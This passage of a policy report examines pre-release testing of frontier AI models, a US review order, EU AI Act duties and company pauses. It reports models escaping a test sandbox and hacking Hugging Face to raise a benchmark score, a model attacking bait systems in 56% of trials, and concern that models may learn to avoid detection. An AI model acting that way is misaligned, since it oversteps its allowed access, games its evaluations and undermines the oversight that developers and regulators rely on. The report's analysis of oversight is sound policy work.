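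Some questions would stay open even with much more time. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed cases of GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because that suggested the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't tell which through ordinary testing before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

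Testers can't always finish evaluating a model after its release either, even though they have more time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the AI news site deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 even when it was public. The model's safeguards blocked some of their test prompts and routed others to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would keep all prompts for 30 days.

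### How the companies defend their testing

The companies reply that the time outside evaluators get is a poor measure of how much a model is tested, because most testing happens inside the company, starts earlier and continues after release. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly through automation.

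Astra's system card shows how much testing a company can automate. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given earlier models and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each carry out the next step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. That would take almost 23 years on one chip but 40 hours on 5,000 chips running at once.

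Outside testers can also save time by working with the same company repeatedly. Four private firms tried to break Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI says that earlier launches had made such testers familiar with its policies and systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The company has also asked outsiders to review its methods when repeating an experiment would take too much computing power. The review for gpt-oss took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response.

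Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own work before release, which gave Anthropic evidence no outside group could collect in ten days. The company also hired other firms to attack the public version's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests.

These are good reasons not to treat "three days" as the total time anyone spent testing Astra. But a company has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests, and a quick release also leaves it less time to use the model internally. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment was somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5's, because it had used the newer model less internally.

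Both companies publish long reports of their results. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and the one for their predecessors is 319, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer had recently read very similar documents for three other Claude models and decided to skip parts that hadn't changed much. Long reports let outsiders check more claims, but only if they have time to read one report before the next is published.

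Publishing results also lets a company correct them. OpenAI clarified the limits of Astra's alignment tests six days after release. On 22 September, 19 days after release, it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. Nineteen days is about a third of OpenAI's median interval between models.

OpenAI's outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. It pays testers who accept payment, but payment never depends on the results. METR says that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report didn't change any conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

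### The case for 20 working days

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, says that giving testers at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the minimum conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

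Twenty business days is four weeks. METR had half that time with Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had less than a sixth of it with Opus 4.6. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest. METR first got access exactly 20 weekdays before the release, but it worked on the model for only three weeks and shared its preliminary results six days before the release.

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with one to three weeks can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. With four weeks or more, they can do much of this and so have more confidence in the result. The argument assumes that staff numbers stay the same, so a longer period means more hours of expert work.

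The same paper also describes the drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the testers, and the release may be delayed. The model may also change so much during the four weeks that the test results apply to a different version from the one customers get. Starting early therefore saves time only if the model is nearly finished.

Developers could give testers 20 business days without releasing models less often. Four weeks is half of OpenAI's median interval of 56 days, so the assessment ratio would be 0.5. If OpenAI added a four-week test to every finished model, each would come out four weeks later, but it could still release one every 56 days because it develops several at once. The testers would need more people, though, because one team working without a break could cover only two companies that each released a model this often.

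A company would still lose a lot by accepting the delay if its rivals didn't. The median model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index stays there for about seven weeks, so a developer that waits four weeks could give up more than half of its time in the lead. This gives companies a reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone over a promise they make alone.

A minor update probably doesn't need the full testing period, and AEF-1's wording allows for a shorter one. But somebody has to decide whether an update is minor before testing begins.

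Extra days also help less if testers can only ask questions and read the answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. With white-box access, testers can see and alter the model's internal workings, which can reveal dangerous abilities that questions miss. This access also raises the risk that somebody steals the model or learns how it works. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and deeper access for large jumps in ability, along with more information about the model's training and safeguards. Testers might discover less about hidden behaviour from four weeks of questions than from two weeks with access to the internals, although they would need time to learn how to use that access.

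### When research describes a model that has been replaced

Academic studies take longer than pre-release tests, partly because other researchers review them before a journal publishes them. Suppose a researcher began testing GPT-5.2 on its release day in December 2025, finished a paper in three months and published it in a journal six months later. By then OpenAI had released five newer models, from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6 Astra. If the researcher had posted the paper online as soon as it was finished, only two newer models would have been out.

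This illustration can't show how late real studies usually are. To measure that, someone would have to compare the models tested in a large sample of papers with the newest ones available on the day each paper was published. The result would depend on the field, since a medical trial with patients takes longer than a set of automated tests.

A late study can still be useful if newer models share the weakness it found, just as crashes under old software were good evidence about Tesla's Autopilot. To check whether they do, other researchers need to run the same test on the old model and the new one. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that outsiders should keep stable access to a model after its developer has replaced it. Outsiders often lose this access, as they did with Opus 4.1 a year after its release.

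## Government assessment of frontier models in the United States and the European Union

Outside testers depend on the access a company gives them. Governments can demand more access, but they have to work to the same release dates. In June 2026 the United States created a voluntary review that lets its security agencies examine a model for up to 30 days before release. EU law requires developers to assess the risks of their most capable models, and the EU's regulator can step in afterwards. Neither system makes a company wait for official approval, whereas the FAA does so for each new version of an airliner.

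### How 90 days became 30

The US government was already testing some models before release. According to EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers on 5 May 2026. The department had older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these left out other frontier companies and didn't provide for public reporting of the tests.

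The White House wanted a more formal arrangement because new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that under a draft order, the government would ask companies to share their models at least 90 days before public release. The draft itself, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was looser, allowing for government access "up to 90 days" before a company gave the model to selected partners.

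A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests, telling officials what they expected their models to do. Agencies now felt ready to test models on their own. This probably takes longer than checking what a company says about its model.

Some AI companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned him that a review could slow American companies down, help China and eventually become compulsory. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had called for mandatory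 testing, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with a limit of 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter period. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the outcome a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because the rest of the text had barely changed.

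The 30 days therefore look like a compromise between 14 and 90 rather than an estimate of how long the tests take.

### From classified tests to public release

The order appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out the following steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
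2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then gives the model to "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government. They are meant to use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.
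5. The developer releases the model to the public.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though some reports describe them as the time before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before public release. If a model had a full 30-day review and then a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's 13 days, 43 days would pass between government access and public release.

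The order sets no standard that a model must pass, and it explicitly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. A developer can decline to take part, or can release a model even if the NSA has concerns about it.

The designation also depends only on cyber ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if the agencies define covered models narrowly, major developers stay out, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about many models could make government systems a target for attackers.

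### How 30 days compares with release intervals

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the US maximum is close to the minimum of 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most outside testing.

The table divides the three periods under discussion in May by the median intervals between releases. The last column uses Little's Law, which gives the number of models under review at once as the release rate multiplied by the length of the review. The release rate comes from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite. He noted that companies had recently released six models in three months.

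| Review period | Share of OpenAI's interval (56 days) | Share of Opus's interval (70 days) | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% | 20% | about 1 |
| 30 days | 54% | 43% | 2 |
| 90 days | 161% | 129% | 6 |

A full 30-day review takes about half the time that an OpenAI model typically remains the newest in its line. The review happens before release, so it doesn't reduce that time. Like a four-week outside test, it may delay each model but doesn't necessarily make releases less frequent.

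A 90-day review would be harder to run. At OpenAI's median release interval, the government would receive the next model 34 days before officials had finished reviewing the current one, so they would need a second team for OpenAI alone. Even a 30-day review is longer than the shortest gaps between releases. GPT-5.4 came out 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex, so a full 30-day review of GPT-5.4 would have had to begin two days before GPT-5.3 Codex was released.

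Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, accept that a 90-day delay would be a real disadvantage in a fast race. They think the cyber threat justifies it, but doubt that CAISI has enough resources to review every model that might arrive in that time. The shorter limit eases this problem by reducing the number of models under review at once from six to two, but it also cuts the time for each review from 90 days to 30.

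The order doesn't mention updates. A developer that has had one version reviewed may need to ask again about the next, even if the change is small. If the threshold stays the same, almost every new flagship model will eventually exceed it, because each tends to be more capable than the last. The agencies would then have to raise the threshold, add staff or spend less time on each model. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell which they have chosen.

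### Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra

The government's strongest action in 2026, placing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, took place outside this process. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and almost eight weeks before the review framework was due. The controls "effectively" took both models off the market, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Anthropic made them available again after working with the government to strengthen their security.

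*The Captured Exception*, an essay critical of the government, dates the restriction to ten days after the order, which is three days after Fable 5's release. According to the essay, the rules were about foreign users, but Anthropic reported that it had no realistic way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

This could be an argument for reviewing models before release. If officials had raised their concerns in May, customers wouldn't have come to rely on a product that disappeared within days. But the case also makes the review look less voluntary. Although the order lacks the threat of refusal that Carpenter and Ezell emphasise in drug approval, companies now know that the government can stop a model by other means.

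The next cases went more smoothly. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the public release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to Forlini, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But GPT-5.6 can't have had a full 30-day review under the order. Its partners received it on 26 June, so the review would have had to start on 27 May, six days before the order existed.

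GPT-6 Astra was one of the first major models released after the framework was ready. A full review before its limited release on 3 September would have required OpenAI to give the government the model by 4 August, the day the White House first presented the finished framework to companies. OpenAI could have done so, since it was already cooperating with the government, but a shorter review seems more likely.

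Both OpenAI models reached selected organisations before the public, as the order envisages. Unlike an extra month of testing, this staged release lets real organisations use the model while the developer can still easily change or withdraw it. However, partners who use a model to repair their own systems may learn little about how criminals would use it.

### The framework that nobody may copy

The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and three days later presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It decided not to publish the framework. The companies had commented on a draft, but they weren't allowed to scan or photograph the final document and now largely rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

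Public information about the framework comes mostly from people briefed on the meeting, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part.

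The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the finished product. This avoids one problem with testing checkpoints, since the results will apply to the version that customers get. But if testing finds a serious flaw, the developer will already have planned a launch and will have little time to fix it.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The best reason for the exemption is that the leading open models are usually somewhat less capable than the leading closed ones. That reason weakens each time an open model catches up with a closed one that the agencies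 considered worth reviewing.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticised the secrecy on X, writing that the United States couldn't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the largest companies, because smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the briefings. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) says that a company may not volunteer for a review it knows little about.

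The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing the government for the framework under freedom of information law. The government sent the group 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

The White House declined to explain its decision to Axios. It has plausible reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers who knew the questions could train their models to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers. But the government could publish most of the framework without revealing any test, including who decides, how long the review lasts, what counts as an update and how a company can challenge a designation. The FDA publishes its review procedures and targets while keeping companies' trade secrets confidential.

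The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The article proposes independent assessments by government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from AI developers. It also calls for the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, which gain early access to the most capable models and possibly an advantage over their competitors. The article acknowledges that another assessor would need more time. With a 30-day limit, that time would have to come out of the existing review unless the assessor worked alongside the agencies.

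The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the system as "de facto" licensing. That description is partly right, because the June restrictions showed that a company may lose access to its customers if it ignores the government's concerns. But a licence normally has published conditions, and a company that meets them can expect to get one. Companies have no such assurance under this system.

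The framework also has no procedure for reporting incidents publicly. This omission stood out after OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies in October to report incidents. At its median release interval, OpenAI would release two more models in those 120 days.

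### Why the UK institute may have lost access

The order lets developers and the US government choose trusted partners together, but it leaves unclear whether a foreign government can be one. The question was still open in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the British government didn't respond to requests for comment. A few weeks later, Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of the early tests of Mythos 5.1.

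OpenAI let the same institute test Astra before releasing it in the same week. If the framework generally banned sharing covered models with foreign governments, it would presumably have prevented that too, unless the NSA hadn't designated Astra as covered. Anthropic hasn't given a reason, but a decision about Mythos in particular seems more likely. The government had put Mythos's predecessor under export controls in June, so Anthropic may have been reluctant to send the new version abroad, or officials may have asked it not to.

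The loss affects the speed of testing as well as diplomacy. Two governments that share results can divide the tests, giving each more time for its part. If only American agencies have access, they must run all the tests in the same 30 days, and other countries must start from scratch when the model is released.

### What EU law requires at release

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly and has applied to new ones since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. All the leading frontier models probably exceed this threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen during training.

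The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks the tests reveal. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are compulsory, unlike the American review, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies with the law in another way. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. Of these, the American designation covers only cyberattacks.

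Before release, a signatory completes a full risk assessment and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. It then sends a report with its evidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the day of release, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore receive the complete evidence three weeks after release, a delay equal to more than a third of OpenAI's median interval between releases.

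The EU AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, but they will retire most of those models before then. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 4 more than a year before the deadline.

### Updates, and models similar to earlier ones

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model through everything its developer does to it after the main pretraining run. For example, if OpenAI built GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the same base model, they would legally count as one model with an update, although users saw two releases. This matches the distinction between generations and derivatives fairly well, and it spares a company from restarting its compliance work whenever it adjusts a model's training.

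Updates can still require a new assessment. Under the code, a signatory must revise its report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, which might happen if further training makes the model much more capable, the model gains new tools, or a serious incident occurs. If the company makes such a change itself, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the updated version.

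Signatories also have to send a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. At OpenAI's pace, this duty will rarely matter, because three newer versions usually come out within six months and a large change to any of them would already have required a new assessment.

The most important concession is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For each risk, the developer compares the new model with a reference model for which it has completed the full process and found the risk acceptable. To qualify, the new model must introduce no materially different ways for the harm to happen, score no higher on short tests of the relevant abilities (apart from minor increases that don't add materially to the risk), and have no other known difference that would increase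 the risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model's ability to help with biological weapons and then produces a cheaper version. If the cheaper version scores slightly lower on biology tests and has the same safeguards, the company can reuse most of its earlier assessment. If the cheaper version can also operate laboratory equipment by itself, the company can't do this, regardless of the biology scores, because the earlier assessment didn't consider that route to harm.

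The concession should help most with cheaper versions and minor updates. Judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is only a rough guide, GPT-5.1 might have qualified and Opus 4.5 probably wouldn't have.

Short tests are also much better at measuring what a model can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved, although it was numbered as a small step from a model already on sale. Developers can misjudge how similar two models are, much as Boeing misjudged its changes to MCAS, so it would be sensible to repeat some behaviour tests even on versions that qualify.

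### What the AI Office can do

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to risks the office has missed.

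These powers are stronger than anything in the American order, but most of them apply after release and take time to use. The Commission has to let a developer respond, and the developer can go to court. Experience with another EU law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that a disputed case may take almost two years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and issued its first fine in December 2025. At its median interval, OpenAI would release 12 models in that time. The Commission could act sooner in an emergency, but it would need strong evidence, most of which the developer would hold.

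The number of specialists is another limit. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on other tasks, such as promoting European AI and preparing rules for other kinds of AI system. It has sought outside contractors to help develop tests. At the rate of new flagships that Segreto counted, the office would have about seven cases open at any time if it took eight weeks to study each report and get answers to its questions. The Commission's broad definition of a model reduces this number by treating many releases as updates, but someone still has to check whether developers have classified them correctly.

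### Regulating the developer instead of each model

Some researchers would avoid this race by focusing regulation on the company. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply the rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, rather than to models above a certain size. A regulator might then examine how a company protects its models from theft, tests them and uses them internally, and who has the authority to stop a release.

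The best argument for this approach is that companies change more slowly than their models. A six-month inspection is too slow to assess a model that will be replaced in two months, but it can still usefully assess a company's security or testing procedures, which may stay much the same through several releases. At OpenAI's median interval, one inspection a year would cover the procedures behind six or seven models. The regulator's workload would depend on the small number of large developers rather than on how often they release models.

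It would also cover risks that a review before release can miss. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it, and thieves could steal it during that time. A regulator that waits for releases might never review a model that doesn't go on sale.

Existing rules already add some supervision of the company to the assessment of individual models. The EU code requires each signatory to have a safety framework that covers all its most capable models, and to review it every year. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Both sets of rules also require a report on each new model.

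The main weakness of regulating only the developer is that an approved procedure can still produce a dangerous model, just as Boeing's procedures failed to catch the flaws in MCAS. AI developers are in a worse position than Boeing, because nobody yet knows which training and testing procedures reliably produce a safe model. An inspector can confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised, but that doesn't show the tests were good enough. A threshold based on spending could also miss a smaller company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training it on a larger model's answers.

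Spot checks would reduce the first problem. If a regulator fully tested one OpenAI release a year, chosen without warning, it would examine about one in six or seven, and the company would have to prepare every release as if it might be chosen. The regulator could also compare its results with the company's. If the company had missed something serious, the regulator would have reason to doubt its assessments of the other models.

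## Pauses and waiting periods chosen by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to slow down in the second half of 2026. They stopped or delayed some training and held back some releases, and Anthropic also promised to wait before using new models in research. These measures have different effects, because a company that delays a release can keep training and using the model.

### OpenAI's pause before Astra

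In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 30 July 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

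On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, which had no part in the breach. OpenAI defines that level in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous abilities. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model wherever it worked as an agent.

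OpenAI staff said at a conference that week that the security work had also slowed testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment. The largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. By then, the company had made several changes:

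- It isolated programs that run model-written code more strongly and restricted their access to the internet.
- It added detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity.
- It applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training.

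The monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after also promising to let government agencies test it.

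These results compare two models, so they can't show how much the pause improved Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining and must have begun well before August. The new isolation and monitoring more clearly came from the pause.

### How long the delay was

OpenAI has never published its original release date, so outsiders can only estimate the delay. The reinforcement learning pause lasted 14 days, and the release came 27 days after the 7 August announcement, so a delay of two to four weeks seems likely. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back didn't delay this version. If that hold began with the pause Altman described, it lasted at least 29 days.

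Astra still came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, exactly OpenAI's median interval, so release dates alone don't show that OpenAI paused anything. The interval would have been 42 days without a two-week delay, and 29 days without a 27-day delay, about the same as the shortest gaps between the company's main models.

### What Anthropic announced in November

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's pause by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies had to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

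Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants time to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay could be extended if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

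Six weeks is also the median gap between Anthropic's releases when Opus and Fable are counted together. The company may not lose a release to the delay, since it can keep improving its existing base models through post-training.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause will last until the company improves its filters against misuse, so it has no fixed end date.

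The last measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check how much a pause really changes a company's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They could answer that question if they can see the original training schedule and are free to publish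 their findings.

### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate the effect of the six-week training delay. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even so, roughly 95% of the training delay does not carry over to dangerous capabilities.

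Lifland explains that Anthropic is delaying a training run while continuing its research. Meanwhile, staff can still test new training methods and use existing models to write code and plan experiments. They can then apply what they have learned to the run when it starts in January.

What Anthropic loses is mainly the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's own model, shows why this loss can be small. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast and arrives 42 days late, the delay to later milestones is

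delay = 42 × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If a new model speeds up research by 6% (*s* = 1.06), a six-week delay would set research back by about 2.4 days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set it back by 21 days. A six-week delay would therefore matter more when each new model speeds up research a great deal.

The estimate also covers only one purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve the security of its weights, the next model will be harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as before.

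A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to prevent full **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI models build ever more capable successors without human involvement. Lifland estimated the effect of both waits on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate their effect on when superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would arrive.

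| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can fully automate AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The two sets of figures agree well, but they come from the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

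Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that preceded the November one, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock find that even the longer proposed wait gains only about four months, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days and wants companies to stop altogether. He supposes that six more generations of Claude may be enough to reach extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

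### How a fixed wait before internal use would work

Anthropic's wait starts when training ends, but developers often go on adjusting a model for months, so a company has some choice about when that is. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints of the model.
2. It computes a hash of each one and files it with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the exact weights, so changing the weights changes the code.
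3. Filing the hash starts the clock. For a minimum number of calendar days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After the wait, they may use it for other work, including research on new models.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply to a whole family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a particular checkpoint early, for instance to stop another model that was already causing damage.

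The developer could continue to train the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too but decided against it, partly because that would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. A company could therefore file a new hash every day and, after the first wait, always have a 10-day-old checkpoint that was allowed to do research.

A company could try to evade the rule in several ways. It could claim that a new model wasn't capable enough to count, though annawang proposes a penalty for developers whose claim turns out to be wrong. It could easily describe ordinary research as safety testing, since both may involve giving a model difficult programming tasks. Because continued training is allowed, it could also put useful research problems into the model's reinforcement learning and keep the solutions. A hash proves only which weights the company filed,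 so an auditor would also need records of how staff used them.

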